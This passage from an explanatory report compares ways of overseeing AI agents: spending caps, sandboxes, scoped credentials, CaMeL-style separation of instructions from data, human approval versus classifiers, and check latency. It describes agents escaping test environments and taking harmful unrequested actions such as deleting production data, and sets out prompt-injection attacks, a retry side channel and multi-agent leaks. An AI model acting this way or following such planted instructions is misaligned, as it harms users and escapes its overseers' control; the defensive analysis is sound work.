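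Tiering can also fail when small steps add up to something harmful, because each step can qualify for the lowest tier. Auto mode partly addresses this. If an agent writes a harmful script inside the project, the edit passes unchecked, but the classifier evaluates the script's contents when the agent tries to run it.

For money, Aldridge and Krawciw put the idea of a running total into a formula. If v(a) is the value of an action, the agent may act alone only while

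v(a) ≤ κ and Σ v(a) ≤ K

where κ is the limit for one action and K the limit for all actions within a set period. With κ at $500 and K at $2,000 a day, an agent could issue five refunds of $400, and the sixth would stop it pending review. Aldridge and Krawciw would also add up the totals across agents that share a model, because a single faulty update could affect all of them.

A cap does not help when one early mistake causes errors in later steps. IMDA describes a supply-chain agent that invents an inventory figure, causing later steps to order too much or too little stock. Recording a number looks like a low-stakes action, and the order that follows may look normal. To assign the first step to the right tier, a company would need to know which later decisions depend on it.

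Companies can also look for tiering errors by auditing actions that skipped the full check. A reviewer at Dayos examines a sample of the agent's low-risk work every two weeks, and ClinGuard's monitoring can lower an agent's autonomy within seconds of a warning sign. Audits are good at finding frequent mistakes, but a clean sample is weak evidence against rare disasters. If 1,000 independent actions cause no harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at 95 percent confidence. An error can also remain in place for two weeks between reviews, which is acceptable only if the company correctly classified the action as reversible.

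## The case for limiting what a system can do instead of judging what it does

Checking every action and checking only the risky ones both depend on recognising a bad action in time. Where checks are too slow or too often wrong, some designers remove the agent's ability to take dangerous actions before it starts work. For example, an online shop that doesn't trust its classifier to spot a fraudulent 4,000-dollar refund could give the agent a payment account that can't pay out more than 50 dollars at a time.

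Saltzer and Schroeder set out this idea alongside complete mediation as the principle of least privilege, under which a program holds only the powers its task requires. Something still has to enforce the limit while the agent runs, usually the payment system or the operating system, but nobody has to judge whether a particular refund is deserved.

### Kinds of limit

A sandbox isolates an agent by giving it copies of the files and tools it needs. If a programming agent deletes every file in the sandbox, only the copies are lost, so there is no need to judge whether each command is destructive. Most of the delay comes from setting up the sandbox, which happens once, and commands then run without a classifier call. Someone still has to judge the finished work before it goes into the real project.

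A narrowly scoped credential is a key that works only for certain operations. The shop's agent might have a key that can refund an order to its original payment method but can't change a customer's bank details, so nothing has to judge whether each call falls within the agent's job. Scoping adds almost no delay because the payment system already checks the key on every call. Tallam traces the approach to macaroons, credentials whose conditions can narrow the holder's authority but never widen it. Scoping also reduces the damage from a confused deputy, a program that someone with fewer powers tricks into misusing its own.

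Caps replace the judgement of whether each payment is honest with a bound on the total loss. If κ is the largest payment allowed, r the number of payments allowed per hour and T the hours until somebody notices a fault, then

loss ≤ κ · r · T

An agent limited to ten refunds an hour, of up to $50 each, could lose at most $7,500 between 6 p.m. and 9 a.m. Checking a payment against a cap is as fast as checking any other fixed rule. If several copies of the agent run at once, though, they have to either consult a shared counter, which adds a network call, or each work within their own part of the budget.

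Staging keeps an action provisional until a set time. The shop's overnight refunds could sit in a batch that the bank collects at six, and the shop could remove any of them before then. It could review the batch once instead of judging each refund before the agent issues it. The agent can keep working while customers wait for their refunds. If nothing checks the batch, staging only delays the harm. It also doesn't suit changes that outsiders see at once, such as a new price on the website.

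The shop could also do without an agent. In a fixed workflow, an ordinary program sets the steps and uses a language model for one part of the job, such as sorting complaints into "broken", "late" and "wrong item". The program then looks up the order and pays the refund. The model has no tools, so nobody has to judge its choice of tool, and the only delay is the model call for sorting. A misleading complaint may still end up in the wrong category, and a customer who would rather keep the damaged machine and get half the money back has no way to ask for that.

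### How CaMeL separates instructions from data

A programmer has to write a fixed workflow in advance, but Google DeepMind's CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) uses a language model to write a new workflow for each request. CaMeL is an example of safety by construction, which means the system's structure rules out a type of failure, so no check has to detect it. The failure here is prompt injection, or hijacking an agent with hidden instructions.

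Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, illustrate the design with a simple task. A user wants to tell Bob about a meeting at three, and Bob's email address is somewhere in a chat channel. CaMeL divides the work between two models:

1. A privileged model receives the user's request and a description of the tools, but none of the chat messages. It writes a short program that reads the channel, extracts Bob's address and sends him the message.
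2. An interpreter, which is software that executes the program, reads the channel and passes the messages to a quarantined model. This model can process untrusted text but can't call any tools.
3. The quarantined model returns an address. The interpreter stores it and uses it to send the message, without showing it to the privileged model.

Suppose someone posts an instruction in the channel to email the company's accounts to an outsider. The instruction may fool the quarantined model, but the program has no step that opens the accounts. Many attacks fail for this reason alone. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found that in 97 of 144 combinations of task and attack from the banking part of AgentDojo, the attack needed a tool or file that the program for the user's task would never use.

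The post could instead give a false address for Bob, and the program would then send the right message to the wrong person. To prevent this, CaMeL adds a runtime check. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and the people allowed to read it, then checks the labels against a policy before each tool call. A policy could block messages to any address from an untrusted source, but Bob's real address comes from the same channel, so the policy would block the legitimate request too.

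### What the separation costs

According to the figures Tallam cites, CaMeL lowered the completion rate on AgentDojo's tasks by seven percentage points, but later tests by other researchers mostly found larger drops. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) divided the tools for AgentDojo's 97 tasks among several cooperating agents and ran CaMeL on each agent with CaMeL's policies switched off. One of the paper's authors also worked on CaMeL. Garby and colleagues ran the 16 banking tasks three times each, with and without the policies, and Nikolaou and colleagues ran all 97 tasks with a small model. The table shows the share of tasks completed when nobody was attacking the agent.

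| Test | Model | No defence | CaMeL, policies off | CaMeL, policies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters-Gill and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | – |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | – |
| Garby and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | – | 66.7% | 37.5% |
| Garby and colleagues | MiMo-v2.5 | – | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| Nikolaou and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5 | – | – | 50.5% |

The tests differ too much to compare rows from different papers, and the banking results come from only 48 runs each. Within each paper, however, the restrictions clearly reduced task completion. CaMeL lowered the stronger model's score by 13 points and the weaker model's by 40, and switching on the policies cut the number of completed banking tasks nearly in half. *SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a competing design, reports a still lower score for an adapted version of CaMeL's released code, which completed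 29 of the 97 tasks but stopped all 629 attacks.

Peters-Gill and colleagues trace most of the failures to programs that were fixed before any data arrived. An ordinary agent can add a step when it discovers it needs one, while CaMeL can only follow the paths already in its program. In several cases, an agent couldn't find data for the requested period and returned data for a nearby one, and the program continued with the wrong figures.

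CaMeL's benefit also depends on the model. With GPT-4.1, it cut the share of successful attacks from 36.1 percent to 0.5 percent. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so on this benchmark the defence made that model less useful without making it safer. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against relying on that result, because stronger attacks have succeeded against every frontier model in a large public competition. The argument for CaMeL is that its separation should also hold against attacks nobody has tried yet.

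*ToolFence* (2026) found that CaMeL was also significantly slower than defences that filter text or adjust the prompt, partly because its models have to write longer programs. A company could avoid some of this delay on a recurring task by preparing the program in advance, which would bring the system close to a fixed workflow.

### Successors to CaMeL

CaMeLoT examines the whole program before any tool runs. In one of its examples, an agent that investigates security alerts must get approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL would detect a missing approval only at the last step, after a long investigation. CaMeLoT detects it at the start and returns the faulty path to the model to fix. It can check 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo policies in advance. Most of the others depend on facts available only during the run, such as who can read a file at that moment.

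CaMeLoT can also check rules that require an action to eventually happen, which Schneider's monitors could not enforce. The interpreter follows the program exactly, so CaMeLoT can verify that every path that opens an incident ticket later resolves or escalates it. In a test with seven unsafe plans, CaMeLoT caught all seven and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. That comparison provides little evidence of how often such plans occur, because Nikolaou and colleagues chose the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express. A correct plan can still fail if the ticketing system is down.

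Garby and colleagues found a leak in CaMeL. When a program fails, CaMeL tries again through an outer loop that it doesn't track. Whether a policy blocked the attempt can reveal one bit of secret information, such as whether a bank balance exceeds some amount, and with enough retries an attacker could learn the whole balance. Their agent, Randori, closes this gap by testing its program in a simulated world, where mistakes have no effect, before running it once in the real one. With GPT-5.2 and its checks on, Randori completed 75 percent of the banking tasks, twice the share that CaMeL completed with its policies on.

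Part of that gain comes from letting the model declare, before it receives any outside data, that the program may trust certain values. Only two of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay whatever a file specified, and the attacker had changed the file. Separating instructions from data can't help much when the user has told the agent to do what the data specifies.

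The separation can also fail when agents pass data to each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applications. The database contained a hidden instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address. One agent copied the summary, with the hidden instruction, into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the request as coming from its user and sent the email. In the revised design, agents pass such data through a separate channel that the privileged model can't read. None of the benchmark's attacks succeeded against this design, but GPT-5.5's completion rate fell further, from 73.2 to 66.0 percent.

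### Upkeep, access and escape

Limits need updating just as rules do, since each new payment method requires a wider credential, a new cap and a way to reverse mistakes. Similarly, CaMeL's privileged model writes the program before any tool has returned a result, so each tool's description has to specify the format of its results. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add these descriptions to the benchmark, which they consider a modest, one-time job. That is reasonable for a stable set of tools but less so for a company that adds tools every week.

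Useful work also often needs the access that isolation removes. Anthropic notes that anything requiring the network or the host computer breaks a sandbox's isolation. A programming agent, for example, may have to download a software package before running a test. The company running the agent could allow access to one approved package site, but the agent could then install a malicious package from it, or send data out if the site accepts uploads. Isolation can also fail outright. In 2026, AI agents reached outside systems from some test environments that were supposed to contain them.

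Limits also don't prevent mistakes within them. An agent with a 50-dollar refund cap can still repeatedly refund the wrong customer, and a sandbox doesn't make the code written inside it correct.

Supporters of limits can accept all this and reply that limits and checks fail in different ways. A persuasive message may fool a classifier or a model judge but has no effect on a spending cap. *Bounded Agents* (2026), which studies limits on delegated authority, tested this kind of protection by inserting malicious tool calls into the agent's run, as if an attacker had already taken over the model. The result depended mostly on enforcement outside the model. However, a cap can't distinguish an honest claim from a fraudulent one, while a classifier often can.

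Suppose a classifier misses one fraudulent refund in ten, each claim is for $400, and the shop caps refunds at $2,000 a day. If a thief submits ten claims in a day, the shop would lose about $400 with only the classifier and $2,000 with only the cap. If the thief submits 100, the shop would lose about $4,000 with only the classifier but still $2,000 with only the cap. Using both keeps the loss to the lower figure in each case, but once the thief has used up the day's cap, honest customers have to wait for their refunds.

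This only works if the two protections don't share a blind spot, as a credential and a classifier might with outgoing calendar invitations.

### Where limits work best and worst

Limits suit narrow, repetitive tasks. A company can watch a refund process for a month, list the permissions it uses and remove the rest. Limits also suit tasks with hard deadlines, because designers make the difficult decisions about what to allow in advance. A trading system with a thousandth of a second to act has no time for a model to judge an order, but it can check the order against a maximum size. But forbidding actions isn't enough where stopping is dangerous. A vehicle that is blocked from driving on still needs a safe manoeuvre, which a backup controller would have to supply.

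Limiting what a system can do is hardest for open-ended work, because nobody can list beforehand what the work will need. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. On AgentDojo, a CaMeL program contained about five tool calls and four branches on average. The programs for screen work needed about 41 calls and 40 branches to cover what might appear on the screen, and roughly half of the steps went unused in any one run. The adapted agents kept at most 57 percent of the performance of frontier models, although some small models improved.

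Scoping is difficult here too, since a click at the same point on the screen might log in or delete data. An attacker can also exploit the branches prepared in the plan. In one attack, an advertisement contained a fake cookie notice. The approved plan had a branch for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and arrived at the attacker's site without departing from the plan.

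A request to find out why a website is slow would be harder still. The agent might have to read logs, query a database or restart a server, and nobody knows which until it starts looking. If the company grants all those powers in advance, it again needs a check on when the agent may use them.

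## The case for keeping a person in control, and how well human review works

The company could have a person do that check. Before restarting the server, the agent would ask an engineer, who might know that customers are in the middle of paying and tell it to wait. Supporters of human control would keep this arrangement even after classifiers improve.

### How much a person hands over

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues for keeping a person in control. Its four authors worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The paper sorts agents into five levels by how much of a program's behaviour the model controls. The last column of the table applies these levels to the online shop.

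| Level | What the model controls | What people still control | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | The whole program | Drafts a reply to a complaint |
| Router | Which prepared path the program takes | What happens on each path | Sorts the complaint as "broken" or "late" |
| Tool call | How a function runs | Which functions run | Fills in the refund amount |
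| Multi-step agent | Which functions run, when and how, and whether to continue | Which functions exist | Looks up the order, pays the refund and writes to the customer |
| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which it writes and runs | Nothing | Writes and runs its own refund program |

Mitchell and colleagues define full autonomy as the ability to write and run code beyond constraints that people set in advance. The term more often means a lack of supervision, where nobody reviews actions before they take effect or can step in in time. An agent can have that ability and still be supervised, or lack it and be unsupervised, so the levels are a better guide to what an agent might do than to whether anyone is watching it. For example, a multi-step agent that pays refunds overnight in an empty office is unsupervised, although it is only at the fourth level. A programming agent that writes a script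 and waits for permission to run it has the top-level ability, but a person can still refuse.

### Why risk rises with autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues reviewed agent products and research, listed 14 values (such as privacy and accuracy), and considered how greater autonomy would affect each. They conclude that risk rises with autonomy, based on argument and examples rather than measured harm.

One reason to keep a person in control is that mistakes spread further as systems become more autonomous. A model that gets a fact wrong may choose the wrong tool. A multi-step agent may then base several more steps on the result, and an agent that writes its own code can turn the mistake into actions nobody planned for.

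Developers also lose a way to contain the damage. At the first four levels, they control the code available to the agent, so they can, for instance, block communication with outsiders. An agent that writes new code may open a route developers didn't foresee. A sandbox weakens this argument because it restricts what any code can reach, but only while the isolation holds.

Mitchell and colleagues add that people are more likely to trust a system wrongly if it is usually right. This is a reason to be wary of autonomy, but it is also a problem for human review, because reviewers come to trust the system too.

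The paper accepts that some benefits also grow with autonomy, including help for users and saved time, but it finds "no clear benefit" in going as far as full autonomy. That is hard to reconcile with how programmers now work. Anthropic reports that among business customers who adopted auto mode, users submit about 25 percent more pull requests. Anthropic sells the product, and the figure counts proposed changes whether or not they are useful, but it suggests that many programmers gain something from letting an agent write and run code without asking each time.

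Others defend full autonomy by arguing that strong AI could compensate for human error, or that artificial general intelligence would have to be fully autonomous. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control even over artificial general intelligence.

The main historical example given for keeping a person in control is a false alarm in 1980, when computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered the error. The example supports human control when reviewers have a second source of evidence and a strong reason to use it, as those people did. Someone who approves an agent's command after reading only the command has no second source.

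### Oversight in the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, its autonomy and the setting.

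Article 14 requires people to approve individual results in only one case, remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The rule has exceptions, including some for law enforcement and border control.

An employer could therefore let an agent reject applicants by itself, as long as someone with the right training can monitor it, overrule it and switch it off. That person would have to look at totals to notice a gap between the invitation rates for men and women.

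These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas of use, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

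### Weapons and the limits of approval

The United States military has had a policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires designs that let the people who command and operate a weapon exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The policy defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Human Rights Watch (2023) observed that the new text dropped the word "human" before "operator", but the text still defines an operator as a person.

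The directive does not ban any type of autonomous weapon. Three senior officials must approve most types before development begins and again before the military fields them. They approve a weapon and its intended use, not each shot. War on the Rocks, a defence publication, argues that the phrase human "in the loop" is misleading because it implies continuous oversight that even conventional weapons lack. In its view, the important human decision is to authorise force before anyone deploys the weapon.

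The level of the decision matters because, for example, the crew of a ship facing dozens of missiles may have no time to approve each interception. The Department of Defense therefore exempts some defensive weapons from the senior review. To qualify, a weapon must defend a staffed base or a vehicle with people on board against time-critical attacks or saturation attacks, which involve too many incoming weapons to handle one at a time. An operator must supervise the weapon, and it may select only equipment, not people, as targets.

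The older Department of Defense text had a similar exception for human-supervised weapons. The 2023 version extended it to the defence of remotely piloted and autonomous vehicles. Breaking Defense reported that this made it easier to develop an armed robot that defends itself.

The exemption removes only the senior review, so the general rules on human judgement and testing still apply. Trained operators must have clear procedures for switching the weapon's functions on and off. If the weapon can't complete an engagement within the time and area its operators intended, it must stop or get further input from them. In effect, the directive makes up for the lack of time by limiting targets, time and place, and by having a person decide when to activate the weapon and supervise it. The limit on targets doesn't fully protect people, since the weapon may mistake a crewed aircraft for a missile.

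The directive's wording may change. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. A week later, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to the defense secretary to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks of any revision that shortened testing or reduced operators' ability to exercise judgement. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, describes a more basic problem, that nobody can agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon. The definition matters because purely semi-autonomous weapons don't have to go through the senior review.

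Military doctrine is also moving away from having a person approve each action. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, targeting guidance revised in April 2026 envisions AI that initiates actions while people monitor it. The guidance also says that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

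Even monitoring needs staff. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The office that helps teach the department's responsible-AI guidelines had filled three of its ten authorised positions. The answers suggest that a policy can call for supervision long before anyone has arranged it, although some of the projects were at an early stage and ten officials are too few to represent the whole department.

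### One dangerous command among the routine ones

Human control prevents a mistake only if the person in charge notices it. Critics of approval prompts say that people stop checking the requests. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of permission requests, but this doesn't by itself show inattention, because careful reviewers would approve the same share if 97 percent of the requests were harmless. Testing whether people notice the harmful requests requires knowing which ones are harmful.

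Anthropic arranged such a test and published the results in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do programming work with Claude Code. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. If they approved the command, nothing dangerous ran. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode's classifier.

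The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent, and the classifier blocked 937, or 89 percent. The published totals also show how often the two agreed:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 |

The right-hand column is more useful for a company that wants both kinds of check. The classifier allowed 116 dangerous commands, and people stopped six of them. If the two had made their mistakes independently, people would have stopped about 16. The commands the classifier missed were apparently hard for people to catch too, so requiring human approval for everything the classifier allowed would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

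People also did worse as sessions went on. They blocked about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level. This fits approval fatigue, in which constant requests wear down a reviewer's attention. Another possible cause is that testers who approved without reading reached their fiftieth prompt sooner, which would put more careless people in the later figures.

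Fatigue can't account for most of the misses, however, because testers approved more than four in five dangerous commands even early in a session. Fewer prompts might slow the decline, but they would not by themselves make these testers good reviewers.

The study has weaknesses as a guide to real work. Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to want the classifier to win, although a vendor ran the sessions. The testers had no project of their own to protect. An engineer looking at a command that would delete her own customers' records would probably pay more attention, and would know what the records were for. But people who know they are being evaluated may also take more care than usual. If independent researchers repeated the study with engineers working on their own code, the results would show how much these differences matter.

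The comparison also counts only dangerous commands, so a reviewer who rejected everything would have scored 100 percent. The result therefore doesn't show which check would let more useful work through.

Even so, modest corrections would not close the gap between 13.6 and 89 percent. Other figures from Anthropic suggest that many programmers do not want to review commands at all. As of June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule to allow some shell commands automatically, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that bypasses permission checks. Without a classifier, these users would often run commands with no check at all.

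### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared the two kinds of review in actual use. From May to June 2026, it took sessions flagged by its safety pipeline from accounts whose owners had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm, from 0 to 10, and for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity score of 7 meant damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a production database.

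Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained harm at least that severe that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Manual approval did worse at every severity level that Anthropic tested.

These sessions came from people's own projects, which addresses one objection to the experiment, but the comparison has two problems the experiment avoided. First, users chose their mode, and those who kept manual approval may have done so because they were working on live systems, where the same mistake does more damage. Second, the flagged sessions are not a random sample, so the percentages don't give the rate of harm across all sessions.

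Suppose users ran 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the pipeline flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto mode sessions. At Anthropic's rates, 63 of the manual sessions and 72 of the auto mode sessions would be seriously harmful, even though auto mode has the lower percentage among flagged sessions. Anthropic's article does not give the numbers needed to rule this out. The production data are therefore weaker evidence than the experiment. They show a difference in the same direction but can't confirm its size.

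### Reviewing plans instead of commands

Defenders of human control can accept these results and argue that companies have been asking people to review the wrong things. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans they are asked to approve, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. Plans appear less often, describe the work in ordinary language and cover choices the user has an opinion on.

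The 39 percent shows that people engage with plans, but not that they notice dangerous ones, since a user may reject a plan because it picks the wrong library or does more than necessary. Anthropic did not plant dangerous plans among the ordinary ones, so there is no figure to compare with the 13.6 percent.

Plans also leave out details that matter. A programmer might approve a plan to delete old branches without realising that the command would match a colleague's branches too. Plan review is better suited to catching a wrong goal than a wrong target, so a company could have people approve the plan and software check the commands that follow for wrong targets.

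Users can also watch the work and step in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that new Claude Code users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for users with around ten sessions. (A turn runs from when Claude starts working to when it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to monitoring the work and intervening when something goes wrong.

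That reading is plausible, but users' reasons for interrupting suggest caution about treating interruptions as a safety check. The most common reason, at 32 percent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17 percent came because Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. Some users stopped it because they had enough help to continue alone. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction however they are supervised. Anthropic adds that software is unusually easy to supervise, because users can test and compare the results before releasing them.

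The user also has to interrupt in time. If an agent spends 20 minutes rewriting the wrong part of a program, the user can stop it and restore the old files. But an interruption would come too late to stop a command that deletes a database in a second, and it isn't possible for systems nobody can supervise. In software terms, a person who watches and interrupts is an asynchronous check.

The agent can also stop and ask a person for clarification. Claude Code did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on the most complex tasks it asked more often than users interrupted it. This helps when the agent is unsure, but an agent won't ask when it is confident and wrong.

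### Saving people for irreversible actions

If people can review only a few actions carefully, irreversible ones are obvious candidates. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls from customers who build their own agents on its models. About 0.8 percent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 73 percent appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 80 percent came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions.

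At that rate, one action in 125 would need a person's approval. A reviewer would reach the fiftieth request after about 6,250 actions, compared with 50 if every action needed approval. Fatigue would set in much later, but it is still unknown whether the reviewer would catch more than 13.6 percent of dangerous requests.

The 0.8 percent figure is a poor basis for planning staffing. A model classified the actions from individual tool calls, and Anthropic could not see what happened in its customers' other systems. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where one task may involve dozens of reversible file edits, so long tasks account for a large part of the sample. An agent that answers customers' letters would have a much higher share of irreversible actions. The model also tended to overestimate human involvement, so the 73 percent is probably too high.

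People were involved in some way in 87 percent of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. It concludes from its findings that laws requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and that rules should instead focus on whether people are in a position to monitor an agent and intervene.

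Anthropic sells agents that work with little supervision, so it would benefit from that policy. Its advice is nonetheless close to what Article 14 already requires, and the company makes exceptions to it. It still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in early 2026 Anthropic also rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon took coercive action against the company in response.

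A Pentagon instruction in effect since 8 September 2026 requires a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to security or safety. Developers also remain fully accountable for code they produce with AI, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*.

### Detecting mistakes and holding authority

Accountability is a reason for human control that the experiment with testers does not address. A classifier may recognise a destructive command more reliably than an engineer, but it can't be held responsible for the result or decide that the company should change its policy. Mitchell and colleagues want people to be able to say "no" when a system departs from human values and goals. That power could be worth keeping even if people are poor at spotting individual errors.

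The two purposes need different arrangements. To detect mistakes, a company should use whatever catches the most at an acceptable cost, and for routine commands the available evidence favours the classifier by a wide margin. To keep authority with people, it has to reserve certain decisions for them and give them enough information to decide. Auto mode does some of this by refusing to send private code or secrets to outside destinations. A user who wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command personally, so the user keeps the final decision but can't make it by clicking "approve" out of habit.

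Better information would help in either case. A reviewer who sees only a delete command has to work out its effects. If the prompt also showed that nine of the fourteen branches belonged to other people, the reviewer would have the kind of independent evidence that exposed the false missile alarm. The layer would have to get those facts from the code server, because the agent could pass on its own misunderstanding.

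A company that relies on human approval can also test its staff by Anthropic's method, occasionally planting a request that looks dangerous but does nothing and counting how often they refuse it. If they refuse only one in seven of these requests, as the testers did, the company should not widen the agent's permissions on the assumption that a person will catch its mistakes.

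## Whether the check fits in the time available

Even a human reviewer who refused every dangerous request would be too slow for a robot arm that takes 50 commands a second. Commands arrive 20 milliseconds apart, which is too short for a person to notice a new request. Electronic traders compete over delays thousands of times shorter.

In *Towards Selection as Power*, de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026), who work at the AI lab of the bank Santander, present a governance layer they designed for financial agents. They expect that uses sensitive to delay may need "partial relaxation" of the layer, which is a weaker claim than saying such uses can't have one at all. They left measuring the delay to later work, so testing the claim requires figures from other sources.

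A check fits if it takes less time than the latency budget, the delay a deployment can absorb before it fails at its task or loses its value. Check times and latency budgets both vary widely.

### How long each kind of check takes

Tallam timed 20,000 decisions made by fixed rules, and Microsoft's *Governance Overhead Benchmark* (2026) covers fixed rules in the company's toolkit for governing agents. In *AgentTrust*, Yang (2026) timed both rules and a model judge on the same 300 proposed actions, such as shell commands and file deletions.

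Most figures for classifiers come from filters that read prompts and answers, not tool calls, but the models are similar. Sources for the classifier figures include *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026), *Persona Guardrail* (2026), *Reflex-Guard* (2026) and *Latency and deployment modes*, from the documentation of the open tool AgentGuard. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) and *SAFETY SENTRY* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) report measurements for models that reason before they decide.

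In the table, the median is the delay that half the checks stay under, and the 99th percentile is the delay that 99 in 100 stay under. Tail latency is the delay of the slowest few checks.

| Checker | Measured by | Delay per check | Hardware and method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 fixed rules | Tallam | 0.005–0.015 ms mean, under 0.02 ms at the 99th percentile | Rest of the system simulated |
| Fixed rules only | Microsoft | 0.009 ms median, 0.032 ms at the 99th percentile | Intel i7 computer, no network |
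| Rules, trust check and sealed record | Microsoft | 0.069 ms median, 0.416 ms at the 99th percentile | Same |
| 170 fixed rules | Yang | 1.7 ms median | Apple M4 computer |
| Small classifier (Llama Prompt Guard 2) | *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* | About 9 ms mean | H100 GPU |
| Classifier | *Persona Guardrail* | 19–25 ms median, 57–61 ms at the 90th percentile | One accelerator, no network |
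| Classifier | *Reflex-Guard* | 41 ms median, 326 ms at the 99th percentile | T4 GPU |
| Classifier | AgentGuard | 2–3 s at the 95th percentile | Ordinary processor |
| Model that reasons first | *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* | 0.66 s mean | H100 GPU |
| Model that reasons first | Chen and colleagues | 1.57 s added per step | A40 GPU |
| Model judge (DeepSeek-V3) | Yang | 1.3 s median | Remote service, network included |

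Most of these developers timed their own products. Comparing rows is also risky because the tests used different hardware and settings (*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, 2026). But the judge in the last row took about 100,000 times as long as the rules in the first, and hardware alone is unlikely to explain that gap.

As in McCann's tests, most of the delay with fixed rules came from writing the tamper-evident record, which took 68 percent of the median time for Microsoft's full set of checks. Going from 1 rule to 100 added little delay, raising the median from 0.005 to 0.019 ms. Microsoft (2026) announced the toolkit with a 99th percentile below 0.1 ms. That holds for the rule engine alone, but the full set of checks takes four times as long. Neither figure includes network time, so a company that runs the rules on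 a separate server has to add the round trip.

Classifier speed depends much more on the hardware. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) ran one small classifier in 12 ms on a GPU and 110 ms on an ordinary ten-core processor. AgentGuard's developers aimed to inspect 95 percent of messages within 15 ms, but on ordinary processors inspection took two to three seconds, more than 130 times the target. (Their documentation elsewhere gives a figure of about one second.) They released it anyway, with an exception for offline work and low-traffic systems. For busier systems, they recommend using a GPU, relying on rules alone or inspecting messages after delivery.

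Reasoning makes a check much slower, even on fast hardware. On the same H100, a model that wrote out arguments for and against a prompt's safety took 0.664 seconds, about ten times as long as the 0.067 seconds taken by a model that gave only a verdict.

### Who waits for the check

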